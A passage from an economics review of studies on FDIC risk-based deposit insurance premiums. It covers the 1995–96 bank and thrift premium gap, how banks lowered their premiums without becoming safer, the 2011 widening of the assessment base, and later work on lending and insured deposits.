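| 8: 1A to 3C, 1993 schedule | 6.3 | 8% |
| 3: 1A to 1B, both schedules | 2.4 | 3% |

This scaling and the objections that follow are not Shoukry's own, except where the text names him. They matter because his estimate of the return to risk is too imprecise to show that the smaller differences would work. He estimated the extra return at institutions rated 2 at 1.7 basis points, with a margin of error from about −3.0 to +6.4. The true gain could exceed the cost of a 3-point step or roughly equal the cost of the whole 8-point spread, but it could not plausibly have matched the 16.5 points that the gap between the funds cost.

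The comparison also covers only institutions rated 1 or 2, because those with worse ratings paid more than 23 basis points. A downgrade from 1 to 2 did not raise the premium. The estimate could show whether the premium steps were large enough only if it also held for ratings of 3, 4 or 5.

If extra risk really earned nothing, a bank that cares about profit would have no reason to take more of it even under a flat premium, and any increase in the premium, however small, would satisfy Shoukry's condition. His result would then show that the average well-capitalized institution needed little deterrence. We could infer little from it about weak banks, which in most theories gain the most from gambling, because he excluded them from this comparison.

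The positive link between capital and profit does not show that banks gain from being safer, either. Profitable banks can build capital from their earnings, so higher profit may lead to more capital, not the other way around. Extra capital also raises return on assets because the bank owes less interest. If deposits cost 5 percent and the bank replaces deposits worth 1 percent of its assets with capital, it saves interest equal to 5 basis points of its assets before tax. That would account for a good part of the 8.9 basis points in the table. The owners may still be worse off, since they have more of their own money in the bank and may earn less on each dollar.

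Average profit can also hide what the owners gain at the insurer's expense. Suppose a bank has capital of 5 percent of its assets and adopts a strategy that earns an extra 0.2 percent of assets in 49 years out of 50. In the other year it loses 15 percent and fails. The table shows the average result per year:

| | Good years | Bad year | Average per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole bank | +0.2% | −15% | −0.104% |
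| Owners | +0.2% | −5% | +0.096% |
| Insurer | 0 | −10% | −0.2% |

The strategy lowers the bank's average profit but raises the owners' average profit, because the insurer bears two-thirds of the rare loss. A study that finds no link between risk and average profit therefore cannot rule out strategies like this one.

This objection has a limit. Shoukry's sample covered fairly good years and included only institutions that survived through 1997, so it would have included the extra income from such a strategy but left out most of the failures. That should have made risk look more profitable than it was, yet he found no clear gain. But he measured risk by capital ratios and ratings, which would not necessarily have revealed whether a well-capitalized bank rated 2 might have been making loans with a small chance of very large losses.

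Shoukry acknowledges that his figures are averages and that some banks may still have benefited from taking excessive risk. This matters for deposit insurance because a small number of banks can cause most of the losses.

### Did institutions change category?

Shoukry's more direct test uses the difference in steepness between the two schedules. During the disparity, the gap between the best and worst rates was 27 basis points at the bank fund and 8 at the thrift fund. Bank-fund members therefore had more to lose from a large fall in their capital or rating, and many weak members had more to gain by recovering.

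He tested whether they responded by following institutions from one quarter to the next. One test covered institutions outside category 1A and asked whether they moved to a lower premium. The other covered institutions in 1A and asked whether they moved to a higher one. For each pair of quarters from 1993 to 1997, he estimated:

P(change of category) = G(α + β × Bank + γx), where G(z) = eᶻ / (1 + eᶻ)

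Bank is 1 for a bank-fund member and 0 for a thrift-fund member. The controls, x, include the time since the last examination and the ones he used for profits. The function G turns any number into a probability. β is positive if bank-fund members were more likely to change category than thrift-fund members with similar accounts and ratings, and negative if they were less likely to.

If institutions responded to the steeper schedule, β should be positive for improvements and negative for declines while the schedules differed, and close to zero at other times. The results mostly fit this prediction. Bank-fund members outside 1A were significantly more likely to improve around the time of the disparity, although a significant difference also appeared in the first quarter of 1997, after the rates had become equal again. In the working paper, Shoukry reports that bank-fund members in 1A were significantly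 less likely to decline in most quarters of the disparity and in the two quarters before it, but at no other time.

With so many separate tests, one or two would probably look significant by chance, but it is a poor explanation for a group of significant results around the disparity, especially when the results for improvements and declines point the same way. Something made bank-fund members' categories improve relative to those of thrift-fund members.

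The article presents these effects on a graph but does not convert them into the number of institutions that changed category, so it is hard to say whether the difference was large enough to matter to the insurance fund. A shift of a few dozen institutions would be useful evidence about incentives but would hardly change the FDIC's expected losses.

### The first step cost the same in both funds

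The rate tables are a problem for the explanation based on steepness. A fall from 1A to 1C raised the premium by 17 basis points in the bank fund and 6 in the thrift fund, but a fall to either neighboring category, 1B or 2A, raised it by 3 in both. These steps stayed the same throughout the disparity, because the FDIC kept the differences between categories when it cut bank-fund rates by another 4 basis points for 1996.

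In its August 1995 rule, the FDIC explained that it had widened the premium schedule partly because it worried that the differences between neighboring categories were too small to encourage banks to improve. But it did not change the two smallest premium increases for banks leaving category 1A, which were the increases that more than nine in ten banks would face first.

A bank in 1A might still have considered the effect of later downgrades. Once its rating had fallen to 3, a further fall to 4 would raise its premium by 14 basis points in the bank fund but only 3 in the thrift fund. The steeper schedule therefore gave a cautious bank some reason to avoid risks that could eventually put it in 1C.

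That reason was weak for a healthy bank. Suppose a bank with $100 million of deposits considers a strategy that raises its chance of a rating of 3 by five percentage points, and that one in ten banks rated 3 later falls to a 4. The fall to 1C raises the bank's annual premium by $110,000 more under the bank-fund schedule than under the thrift-fund schedule. The strategy raises the chance of that fall by half a percentage point, so the extra expected cost is $550 a year. Few banks are likely to have changed their lending to avoid that cost.

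The steeper schedule gave the weakest institutions a better reason to improve. The next table shows what an institution saved by moving up one category, in basis points, and how many bank-fund institutions were in each category at the end of 1995:

| Starting category | Saving in thrift fund | Saving in bank fund | Institutions in bank fund |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1B | 3 | 3 | 431 |
| 2A | 3 | 3 | 75 |
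| 1C | 3 | 14 | 92 |
| 2B | 3 | 7 | 22 |
| 2C | 1 | 7 or 14 | 32 |
| 3A | 3 | 7 | 3 |
| 3B | 1 | 14 | 0 |
| 3C | 1 | 3 | 17 |

In the working paper, Shoukry illustrates the stronger incentive with an undercapitalized bank rated 3, which put it in category 3B. Moving up one category would have saved the bank 1 basis point before the change and 14 afterward. These figures are correct, but the bank fund had no institutions in 3B at the end of 1995.

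Three-quarters of the bank-fund institutions outside 1A were in 1B or 2A. They could reduce their premium only by moving to 1A, which saved 3 basis points in either fund. They had more reason than thrift-fund members to avoid a downgrade, and the steps that prevent one might also lead to an upgrade. But only 166 bank-fund institutions had a larger direct reward for improving.

Shoukry's tests combine all improvements and all declines, so they cannot show which moves produced the difference. If the steeper schedule was the cause, bank-fund members should have differed most from thrift-fund members in how often they left or fell into 1C and 2C. If the difference was just as large for moves between 1A and 1B, something other than steepness must have contributed.

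Managers may also have responded to the percentage cut in their premium rather than the amount saved. In 1996, moving from 1B to 1A cut a bank's rate from 3 basis points to zero and a thrift's from 26 to 23. The saving was the same, but eliminating the premium might have appealed to managers more than reducing it by about a tenth. If so, the zero rate mattered more than the steepness of the schedule.

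### What else could explain the changes?

Lower premiums could have moved banks into better categories even if no bank changed its lending. In 1996, a bank in 1B paid 23 basis points less than a thrift in 1B. A bank with $100 million of deposits therefore saved $230,000 before tax, or about $150,000 after tax. If it kept all of that, its capital would rise by a little over 0.1% of its assets in a year. Higher earnings also directly help a bank's CAMELS rating.

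This mechanism would produce the same pattern Shoukry found, with bank-fund members improving more and declining less. But the cause would be cheaper insurance, and a lower flat premium could have had the same effect. The effect would be small in any one quarter, so it probably mattered most to institutions close to a threshold. The mechanism also cannot explain differences that appeared before the rates diverged.

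Another possible explanation is that the samples differed. The category tests used all institutions that met Shoukry's basic conditions, not just the 1,104 he had selected for their similarity, because too few of the 1,104 changed category or paid more than the minimum. He controlled for size, mortgages, capital and ratings, but ordinary commercial banks and thrifts may have differed in ways that the controls missed.

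One example is the Federal Reserve's doubling of its short-term rate between early 1994 and early 1995. Institutions that funded long-term mortgages with short-term deposits were more exposed to this than most commercial banks, and their earnings and ratings may have suffered for some time afterward. The timing would fit the differences both during the disparity and just before it. Controlling for the share of mortgages in each quarter would remove only some of this effect, because two institutions with equal shares could have very different exposure to interest rates.

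Local economies could also have affected the results. According to the FDIC, the California Bankers Association objected to the proposed wider spread, arguing that a bank's category depended heavily on local conditions the bank could not control. Shoukry's tests here did not control for the state of the local economy, so a weaker recovery in places with many thrifts might be mistaken for a response to premiums.

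Shoukry attributes the early differences to anticipation. Examiners might visit a bank only once a year, so a bank that wanted a better rating when the new rates took effect had to start improving beforehand. This explanation is reasonable for the first half of 1995, because the FDIC proposed the steeper schedule that February and banks knew their fund was close to its target.

Anticipation is a less convincing explanation for any effect in 1994. Banks could have expected a rate cut by then, and many had asked for a wider spread, but the FDIC had not yet proposed how much each category would pay. A bank that improved its rating in early 1995 may also have begun the necessary changes many months earlier. The differences that appeared before premiums changed therefore weaken the case that premiums were responsible, though anticipation might explain them.

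But Shoukry may have underestimated the response to steeper premiums. Thrifts could expect to move to the steeper schedule once their fund refilled, and by late 1996 Congress had arranged for that to happen. Thrifts that prepared for the move would have reduced the difference between the two groups.

A change of category is also an incomplete measure of safety. Categories are based on capital and examiners' opinions, and some of the risks that later cause failures affect neither for years. For instance, Shoukry found that thrift-fund members became less liquid during the disparity, which did not raise their premiums.

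Shoukry's study remains the best evidence that steeper premiums can influence banks, because it compares institutions under the same rules at the same time. It gives much less support to the claim that a few basis points are enough. Shoukry leaves it to later research to determine when premium differences become too small to matter. The 1995–96 disparity cannot settle that question for healthy banks, because the first step down from 1A added 3 basis points to the premium in both funds throughout the period.

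## How did banks cut their premiums without cutting their risk?

A bank's premium is its rate multiplied by its base, the amount to which the FDIC applies the rate. In the 1990s the base was domestic deposits. The rate rose with risk, but a bank could pay less without becoming safer by holding fewer deposits or moving them to the insurance fund that charged less. It could also pay in full and earn the money back by taking risks that did not affect its rate. Banks did all three in 1995 and 1996, although most thrift-fund members still paid nearly the full premium.

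### Fewer deposits, more borrowing

Banks mainly replaced deposits with loans from the Federal Home Loan Banks, regional lenders owned by the institutions they serve. The Home Loan Banks lend against collateral such as mortgages, and at the time banks paid no deposit insurance premium on these loans.

Shoukry found that thrift-fund members in his matched sample shifted from deposits to these loans while the two funds charged different rates. In his basic estimate, their deposits as a share of liabilities fell by 0.7 to 0.8 percentage points relative to those of bank-fund members. He considers that estimate too low, partly because thrifts had begun to adjust before July 1995. When he compared 1993 with 1997, the fall was 1.0 to 1.2 points.

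That second comparison measures what remained after the main gap in premiums had closed, along with anything else that changed thrifts' funding over four years, because it uses no data from the period of the disparity. Thrift-fund members still had a small reason to avoid deposits in 1997, because they paid about 6 basis points toward the Financing Corporation's bonds, while bank-fund members paid about 1. The timing also supports Shoukry's explanation, since his quarterly estimates show that thrifts' reliance on deposits fell before and during the disparity and stopped falling when it ended.

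The saving was small. A typical thrift with $100 million of liabilities had about $93 million of deposits and owed about $213,000 a year in premiums. Replacing $1.2 million of deposits saved it $2,760, or 1.3 percent of its premiums, before counting any difference in interest. That helps explain why the premium gap still reduced thrifts' profits so much.

It is less clear why thrifts changed their funding when they did. Their premium rates had not changed, so replacing a deposit saved the same 23 basis points in 1994 as in 1996. Shoukry found no strong effect on thrifts' interest costs from competition with banks that paid less for insurance. He suggests that thrifts may have seen deposits as a lasting disadvantage, since nobody knew how long the gap in premiums would last. They may also have expected to pay more to refill their insurance fund, as they eventually did.

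The change did little to protect the FDIC. When a thrift fails, its Home Loan Bank can take the collateral, which leaves fewer assets for the FDIC to recover.

### Moving deposits to the cheaper fund

Thrifts could not simply transfer to the bank fund, so they tried to move their deposits there indirectly. Seven companies, including TCF and Great Western, applied for bank charters. According to a 1996 American Banker report that Shoukry quotes, they planned to open bank branches at their thrift locations and offer higher interest to get their thrift depositors to switch. TCF's chairman, William Cooper, said that Bank of America paid $2,000 to insure around $200 billion, while TCF, which had only $5 billion of deposits, owed between $10 million and $12 million every year.

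Other banks, known as Oakar banks, already held deposits insured by both funds because they had acquired deposits from thrifts. Each had a running total of deposits that counted toward the thrift fund. When deposits were sold, the seller's total could fall by more than the buyer's rose, because the rules calculated the two changes differently. The thrift fund's base shrank by the difference.

Home Savings of America, an Oakar bank, sold more than $8 billion of deposits to Greenpoint Financial in the middle of 1995:

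| | Before the sale | End of 1995 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Home Savings, all deposits | $43.5 billion | $34.9 billion | −$8.6 billion |
| Home Savings, thrift-fund deposits | about $38 billion | about $31 billion | about −$7 billion |
| Greenpoint, thrift-fund deposits | – | – | about +$3 billion |

Home Savings' thrift-fund deposits fell roughly in line with its total deposits, but Greenpoint's rose by less than two-fifths of the deposits it bought. About $4 billion therefore left the thrift fund's base, even though the customers' insurance had not changed. These figures are approximate because the "before" amounts come from different dates and other transactions could have affected the totals.

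At 23 basis points, Home Savings saved about $16 million a year and Greenpoint paid about $7 million more, so together they saved about $9 million a year. Greenpoint had agreed to pay $660 million for the 60 branches, so the two companies probably had bigger reasons for the deal than saving on premiums.

Home Savings' parent company reported that its thrift-fund premiums fell from $79.9 million in 1995 to $55.1 million in 1996. Shoukry attributes much of this drop to the sale, but the sale probably explains only about a third of it. If thrift-fund deposits stayed near $31 billion, the 1996 bill at 23 basis points would have been about $71 million, or $9 million less than in 1995. The remaining $16 million is close to three months' premiums, which is consistent with the lower thrift-fund rates that began in October 1996.

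Shoukry also looked for deposit sales among bank-fund members generally. He counted an institution as a seller in any quarter in which both its deposits and its number of offices fell. Oakar banks were more likely than the others to be sellers during the disparity. The link was stronger when he counted only deposit declines of at least $10 million and excluded institutions with less than $100 million of assets.

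His measure does not distinguish sales from branch closures, and banks that had recently acquired thrift branches may have had more branches to close. The results are therefore fairly good evidence that Oakar banks were shedding deposits, but weaker evidence that premiums were the reason.

### Earning the premium back

Thrift-fund members also tried to raise their income by holding more loans and fewer assets they could sell quickly. Shoukry calls this a "search for yield". The table shows how thrift-fund members changed relative to bank-fund members after the rates diverged. The two growth estimates adjust for differences in total asset growth.

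| Measure | Relative change at thrift-fund members (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Loans as a share of deposits | +1.1 |
| Yearly growth in loans | +1.5 |
| Yearly growth in securities | −8.9 |

Their cash holdings also fell relative to assets. Securities made up only about 27 percent of these institutions' assets, so one year of securities growth 8.9 percentage points slower would leave the average institution's securities holdings lower than otherwise by about 2.4 percent of its assets.

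This made thrifts riskier because depositors can withdraw much of their money at short notice. A thrift can pay them from cash and can sell most securities quickly, but loans take longer to sell and may sell for less than they are worth. For example, a thrift with $100 million of assets, including $31 million in cash and securities, can meet $31 million of withdrawals without selling a loan. If it moves $2 million of that into new loans, it can meet only $29 million without selling loans, even if every borrower repays.

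Shoukry found no strong evidence that the loans themselves became worse. Thrift-fund members did not shift noticeably toward riskier types, such as construction and commercial loans, and there was no large increase in late payments, foreclosed property or reserves for losses. But bad loans can take years to show up, and his data end in 1997.

A thrift that ran very short of cash might eventually have received a worse rating and paid a higher premium, but a shift of one or two percent of assets would rarely have been enough to lower its rating.

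Thrifts recovered only a little of the cost with this strategy. Thrift-fund members' interest income grew faster around the time the premium gap opened, but their net interest margin (interest earned minus interest paid, as a share of interest-earning assets) fell relative to bank-fund members'. If loans earned 2 percentage points more than securities, moving 2 percent of assets from securities to loans would add 4 basis points to a thrift's pre-tax return. Even after these efforts, the premium gap cost thrifts about 16.5 basis points.

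Most of the change in loans, securities and cash came just before July 1995. Shoukry again attributes this to anticipation, though the rise in interest rates from early 1994 may also have contributed.

### What happened when the FDIC widened the base

In April 2011 the FDIC began charging premiums on a bank's total assets minus its tangible equity, as the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 required. That amount is roughly everything the bank owes, so a loan from a Federal Home Loan Bank adds as much to the premium as a deposit of the same size.

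*The 2011 FDIC assessment on banks' managed liabilities* (Kreicher, McCauley and McGuire, 2013) examines how banks responded. In its example, a large bank that had paid premiums of 10 basis points on deposits and nothing on other borrowing then paid 8 on both. Borrowing lost its 10-point advantage, so the bank had more reason to seek deposits.

Deposits at US-chartered banks rose from 66.7 percent of assets in September 2010 to 72.6 percent at the end of 2011. The increase was greatest at the largest banks, which had relied most on non-deposit funding. Thrifts had done the reverse in 1995, and the shift fits the idea that banks avoid whichever kind of funding carries the premium.

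The wider base probably explains only part of the increase. The Federal Reserve was buying $600 billion of government bonds at the time, and some of the sellers put the money in their bank accounts. Congress had also temporarily removed the limit on insurance for accounts that paid no interest.

A nearly riskless trade provides better evidence. Since 2008, the Federal Reserve has paid interest on reserves, the money that banks keep in their accounts with it. Money market funds and some other lenders could not earn this interest, so they lent to banks overnight at lower rates. In 2010, a bank that borrowed at 18 basis points and earned 25 from the Federal Reserve made 7. Once the FDIC charged premiums on the borrowed money too, an insured bank with a 10-point premium would have lost 3 on the same trade. Most US branches of foreign banks had no FDIC insurance and paid no premium, so they could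 still profit.

Kreicher and colleagues compared insured and uninsured banks between September 2010 and the end of 2011. Reserves as a share of assets rose 5 percentage points more at the uninsured banks, after allowing for size, earlier reserves and home country. During an earlier round of bond purchases, before the base changed, the difference was smaller and could have been due to chance. Overnight interest rates also fell 5 to 10 basis points around when the base changed, so overnight lenders seem to have borne much of the new cost.

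The foreign branches still dominated the trade several years later. Keating and Macchiavelli (2017), in *Interest on Reserves and Arbitrage in Post-Crisis Money Markets*, used daily data on 81 exempt and 105 insured banks from late 2015 to early 2017 to estimate how much of each extra dollar borrowed a bank kept as reserves. They did this for federal funds, which banks borrow in the United States mainly from other banks and government-sponsored lenders, and for Eurodollars, which banks borrow through offices abroad.

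| | Kept from an extra dollar of Eurodollars | Kept from an extra dollar of federal funds |
|---|---|---|
| Large exempt banks | $1.01 | $0.79 |
| Small exempt banks | $0.96 | $0.79 |
| Large insured banks | $1.00 | $1.00 |
| Small insured banks | $0.03, not significant | $0.10, not significant |

Large insured banks also used the trade, but they borrowed less often and in smaller amounts than foreign banks, and only when they could borrow more cheaply. The gap between the Federal Reserve's interest rate and the market rate had recently been about 9 basis points, close to the premium that large domestic banks paid, as we would expect if the premium determined when the trade was worthwhile for them.

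Keating and Macchiavelli acknowledge another explanation. Many foreign banks had to meet limits on their total borrowing only at the end of a month or quarter, while US banks had to meet theirs on a daily average. This also made the trade cheaper for foreign banks on most days.

### Banks near the minimum premium

Kim and Rezende (2019), in *Deposit Insurance Premiums and Arbitrage*, tried to isolate the effect of the premium by comparing insured banks with one another. Between 2011 and 2016, the FDIC used a formula to set rates for small banks in its best category, but charged them at least 5 basis points. Banks with formula rates of 4 and 4.5 therefore both paid 5, while a bank with a formula rate above 5 paid that rate.

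If premiums affect behavior, the relationship between the formula rate and a bank's reserves should bend at 5 basis points, because a higher formula rate costs a bank more only above that point. The banks' condition should change smoothly through that point, so it should not cause a bend. Kim and Rezende looked for this bend among banks with assets between $100 million and $5 billion.

By one estimate, an extra basis point of premium reduced the average bank's excess reserves (those above the required minimum) from about $5.6 million to $0.8 million and raised its overnight lending to other banks from about $3.7 million to $16.7 million.

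These effects are surprisingly large, given that one basis point on $4.8 million is only $480 a year. Switching from reserves to interbank loans would not save even that, because both count toward the base. The market rate on those loans was also usually below what the Federal Reserve paid on reserves, so it is unclear what the banks gained.

The estimate for reserves is imprecise too, with a margin of error running from a fall of about 45 percent to one of 99 percent. It was no longer statistically significant under one of four ways of choosing which banks to compare, or when Kim and Rezende excluded banks within 0.02 basis points of the threshold. The result for lending held up better. Shoukry treats a later version of this research as further evidence that banks were searching for yield. An overnight loan to another bank is somewhat riskier than money at the Federal Reserve, but the study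 does not show that banks became much more likely to fail.

### What a wider base can and cannot stop

A wider base prevents a bank from avoiding premiums by replacing deposits with other debt. The hypothetical bank made an 8-point premium worth paying by replacing $40 million of its deposits. If the same rate applied to everything it owed, switching would save it nothing, and taking the risk would cost the bank more than it earned.

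Shoukry therefore argues that premiums should deter risk more effectively today than his results suggest. He is probably right, but the average thrift in his sample saved only about 1 percent of its premiums by replacing deposits, so removing that saving would have made little difference to it. The wider base matters more for the largest banks, which have more sources of funding. A bank can still reduce this base by replacing debt with equity, but that also gives the FDIC more protection.

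The 2006 merger of the bank and thrift funds, not the wider base, removed the reason to transfer deposits between them. The wider base also does not affect institutions that pay no premium, such as most US branches of foreign banks. When business moves to those branches, the FDIC no longer insures the bank doing it, but the risk to the financial system may remain. Kreicher and colleagues warn that these branches rely on short-term dollar funding, which lenders can withdraw quickly.

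A wider base also does not stop a bank from moving into riskier assets. If a bank sells $10 million of government bonds and lends the money to property developers, its base stays the same. The base can discourage very safe assets, because a premium of 0.07 percent takes more than a quarter of a 0.25 percent return on reserves but little more than 1 percent of the interest on a 6 percent loan. To make the property loans more expensive for the bank, the FDIC would have to raise the bank's rate when the bank made them, before losses reduced its capital or rating.

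## What happened after 2006, when nearly all banks paid and the range widened?

From 2007 the FDIC charged premiums to banks in the best category again, and for the first time it charged some of them more than others. The spread between the lowest and highest rates grew from 27 basis points to 38, and to about 70 in 2009, counting adjustments for how a bank funded itself. Premiums still rose much less than risk did. Studies of these years found that banks lent less after premiums went up and gathered more insured deposits as they became riskier. We can't tell from either finding whether the wider range made banks safer.

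### Four categories in place of nine

The 2006 law that let the FDIC charge its best banks again also gave older banks about $4.7 billion of credits, in recognition of the premiums they had paid before 1996. The FDIC then merged its nine categories into four, mostly because some of the nine had had similar failure rates. Garnett and colleagues give the new schedules. Rates are in basis points of domestic deposits:

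| | Category I | Category II | Category III | Category IV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banks included | Well capitalized, rated 1 or 2 | Others rated 1 to 3, if not undercapitalized | Undercapitalized and rated 1 to 3, or rated 4 or 5 with more capital | Undercapitalized, rated 4 or 5 |
| 2007–2008 | 5 to 7 | 10 | 28 | 43 |
| January–March 2009 | 12 to 14 | 17 | 35 | 50 |
| From April 2009 | 12 to 16 | 22 | 32 | 45 |
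| From April 2009, after adjustments | 7 to 24 | 17 to 43 | 27 to 58 | 40 to 77.5 |

Category I was the old 1A, renamed. The FDIC set a small bank's rate within the category by combining examiners' grades with five figures from the bank's accounts: its leverage ratio, recently overdue loans, loans in more serious trouble, write-offs and profits. It weighted each item by how well that item had predicted a downgrade to a rating of 3 or worse within a year. For banks with more than $10 billion of assets, it used private agencies' ratings of the bank's debt where they existed, an idea it had rejected in 1992. New banks paid the top rate in the category for their first five years.

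A bank's premium could now rise while the bank was still well capitalized and rated 2. But overdue loans and write-offs appear some time after the loans are made, so a bank that had just started lending to weaker borrowers usually would not have paid more yet.

The extra charge was also small. A bank with $65 million of deposits, roughly the median in 2000, would have paid about $13,000 a year more at the top of Category I's 2-point range than at the bottom. The FDIC's historical data supported a range of about 4 points, but the agency had never charged different rates within the best category and chose to start cautiously. It widened the range to 4 points in April 2009.

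The cost of leaving the best category changed after 2006. When a well-capitalized bank's rating fell from 2 to 3, its premium rose by 3 basis points under the 1996 schedule, 3 to 5 in 2007, and 6 to 10 from April 2009. If the rating fell to 4, the premium rose by 17 basis points under the 1996 schedule, 21 to 23 in 2007, and 16 to 20 from April 2009. The 2007 and 2009 increases depended on where in Category I the bank had started.

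The adjustments mainly reflected how much a failure would cost the fund. From April 2009, a bank with heavy secured borrowing could pay up to 50% more, because secured lenders take their collateral before the FDIC recovers anything. Outside Category I, heavy use of brokered deposits, which banks buy through intermediaries, added up to 10 basis points. Long-term unsecured debt lowered the rate by up to 5 basis points, because its holders lose money before the FDIC does. A bank in Category IV with the largest possible additions paid 77.5 basis points.

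After the FDIC widened the base on which it charged premiums in 2011, it could raise the same money with lower rates. From 2016, rates ran from 1.5 to 40 basis points of this wider base, so that range isn't directly comparable with the earlier ones.

### Why the weakest banks still paid too little

The FDIC set the rates for Categories II to IV well below what failures in those categories had cost it. The reason it gave, as in 1993, was that a premium that matched the risk might push a weak bank into failure.

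The crisis that followed showed how large such a premium would have been. Garnett and colleagues report how often banks failed within five years, using the categories they were in between 2007 and 2012. The third column converts those rates into a yearly cost, assuming as before that a failure costs the fund 22.5 percent of deposits:

| Category | Failed within five years | Implied cost per year (basis points) | Premium in 2007–2008 (basis points) |
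|---|---|---|---|
| I, safest quarter | 0.51% | 2 | 5 to 7 |
| I, second quarter | 0.83% | 4 | 5 to 7 |
| I, third quarter | 1.99% | 9 | 5 to 7 |
| I, riskiest quarter | 4.57% | 21 | 5 to 7 |
| II | 4.82% | 22 | 10 |
| III | 13.09% | 59 | 28 |
| IV | 60.60% | 273 | 43 |

These costs are only a rough guide, because the years were unusually bad and the loss rate comes from failures two decades earlier. Even so, costs differed far more than premiums did. A Category IV bank cost about 270 points more than one in the safest quarter of Category I, but paid at most 38 points more. Within Category I, the cost differed by about 18 points and the premium by 2.

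The full cost would have been $2.7 million a year for a Category IV bank with $100 million of deposits. Few banks of that size earn that much even in good years, so the FDIC's worry was reasonable. But low rates for failing banks also give healthy banks less reason to avoid risk, because they know they would never have to pay the full cost of ending up in Category IV.

Banks in the riskiest quarter of Category I failed almost as often as banks in Category II, but their premiums were at least 3 basis points lower.

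### Higher premiums and less lending

The crisis emptied the fund, and the FDIC had to raise premiums when banks could least afford them. Premiums took less than 5 percent of banks' net income before the crisis, nearly 14 percent at its height, and about 8 percent in the years afterward.

In *The Procyclicality of FDIC Deposit Insurance Premiums*, an FDIC working paper, Hess and Rhee (2022) examined how these changes affected lending. Procyclical premiums would amplify the business cycle by rising in recessions and making banks lend less when borrowers need credit most.

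A bank's premium usually changes because its condition has changed, and its condition also affects its lending. Hess and Rhee therefore used changes the FDIC made to its whole rate schedule. In January 2009 it raised every rate by 7 basis points, and in April 2011 it lowered rates by 7 to 10. They used the FDIC's confidential records to identify and exclude banks that moved between risk categories around each change.

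Hess and Rhee compared banks with credit unions, which are nonprofit lenders owned by their customers. Credit unions faced the same economy and many of the same laws, but a different agency insures their deposits. That agency rarely charges premiums, but it did in late 2009 and late 2010, which gave Hess and Rhee two more changes to study. Their data covered 8,151 banks and 5,534 credit unions from 2009 to 2011. As Shoukry had done with the two insurance funds, they measured how much more the outcome changed in one group than in the other, using the quarters just before and after each change. Their controls included size, cash, deposits, loan losses and income.

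The table shows the effect on quarterly loan growth, in percentage points, at the institutions whose premiums changed. The last column covers the same small institutions as the previous column, weighted so that banks and credit unions have similar finances on average.

| Change in premium (basis points) | All institutions | Under $100 million of assets | Under $100 million, weighted |
|---|---|---|---|
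| Banks, early 2009: +7 | −1.6 | −2 | −2 |
| Credit unions, late 2009: about +10 | −1.4 | −1.2 | −0.9 |
| Credit unions, late 2010: about +2 | −0.5 | −0.5 | Not significant |
| Banks, spring 2011: −7 to −10 | +0.3 | +1.2 | +2.5 |

Lending slowed after each premium increase and sped up after the cut. The credit union results strengthen the case that premiums caused these changes, because a problem that affected only banks could explain the first row but not why credit unions also lent less when their own premiums rose. Banks with more than $10 billion of assets did not react measurably to either FDIC change. Small banks rely more on deposits, so the same rate cost them more relative to their size.

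The size of the effect is harder to accept. The increase cost a bank with $81 million of assets, $65 million of deposits and $52 million of loans about $46,000 a year. An effect of 1.6 points means the bank lent about $830,000 less in a single quarter, even though lending less would not have reduced its premium, which depended on its deposits. The increase did make each new deposit 0.07 percentage points more expensive, so some loans would no longer have been worth making. But runs by uninsured depositors, losses on commercial property and several new government programs also affected banks at the start of 2009, and not all of these affected credit unions equally.

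Hess and Rhee acknowledge that it is hard to identify a cause during the crisis, and that other differences between the two groups might have affected their results. They suggest that the 2011 cut had a smaller effect because banks had expected it. Banks had some warning of the 2009 increase too, since the FDIC proposed it in October 2008 and adopted it that December.

### Less lending is not the same as less risk

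The 2009 increase added 7 basis points to every rate. It raised the general cost of insurance but didn't change the extra premium a bank paid if its rating slipped from 2 to 3, so it can't show whether risk-based premiums make banks safer. Karels and Weber had studied the general cost of insurance in earlier data.

Hess and Rhee measured how much banks lent, and they were concerned that banks would refuse loans worth making. They did not test whether the banks became less likely to fail. A bank that lends less may become safer if it holds government bonds instead, but it may also turn away sound borrowers while its existing bad loans stay on its books.

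Their results by type of loan offer some evidence, but it is mixed. Business loans, which they consider particularly risky, fell sharply at banks after the 2009 premium increase. Business lending fell again, relative to credit unions, after the 2011 cut. If higher premiums had caused the first drop, lower premiums should have reversed some of it. Credit unions were also a poor comparison for this type of loan, because business and farm loans made up only about 2 percent of their lending.

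The fall in lending also contrasts with what Shoukry found for 1995 and 1996, when thrifts that paid higher premiums increased their lending and held fewer securities. Both results could be right, because a lender in a strong economy can try to earn back the cost by making more loans, while in a crisis it may have neither the capital nor the borrowers to do so. Higher premiums therefore don't consistently raise or lower lending, and a change in the amount of lending is a poor measure of whether they reduced risk.

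### Riskier banks gathered more insured deposits

If premiums lag behind risk, banks should want more insured deposits as they become riskier, and Flanagan and colleagues found that banks do. The December 2025 version of their study applies several methods to data from 1986 to 2023, and most of the results support this finding.

Flanagan and colleagues first looked at each bank's loan loss provisions, the money it sets aside for loans it expects to go bad, as a share of its loans. When this share was one standard deviation higher, the bank held 0.5 percent more insured deposits in the next quarter. The comparison controlled for lasting differences between banks and for anything that affected all banks at once. Uninsured deposits fell, as we would expect if those depositors were worried about losing money. Total deposits did not change significantly once the comparison also controlled for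 the bank's capital, loans and other characteristics.

Riskier banks also paid 2.2 to 2.7 basis points more interest on insured deposits, or up to about $68 a year on a $250,000 account. This higher interest is the main sign that they were competing for these deposits.

A weak local economy could still have affected both loans and deposits, so Flanagan and colleagues compared branches of different banks in the same county and quarter. Branches of a bank with provisions one standard deviation higher had about 1.9 percent more deposits, though the deposit figures include uninsured deposits.

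Cause might also run the other way, with plentiful insured deposits encouraging a bank to make riskier loans. So Flanagan and colleagues looked for changes in risk that came from outside the bank. They recorded how each bank divided its loans among property, business, consumers, farms and financial firms when it first appeared in the data, and then predicted its share of bad loans in every later quarter:

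predicted bad loansᵦₜ = Σᵢ wᵦᵢ × sᵢₜ

- wᵦᵢ is the share of bank b's earliest loans that were of type i.
- sᵢₜ is the national share of type i loans that were bad in quarter t.

Suppose one bank started with 80 percent property loans and 20 percent farm loans, and another with the reverse. If the national share of bad property loans rises from 1 to 5 percent while that of farm loans stays at 1 percent, the predicted share of bad loans rises to 4.2 percent at the first bank and 1.8 percent at the second. These predictions use each bank's loan mix from years earlier, so neither bank chose the difference in response to its current deposits.

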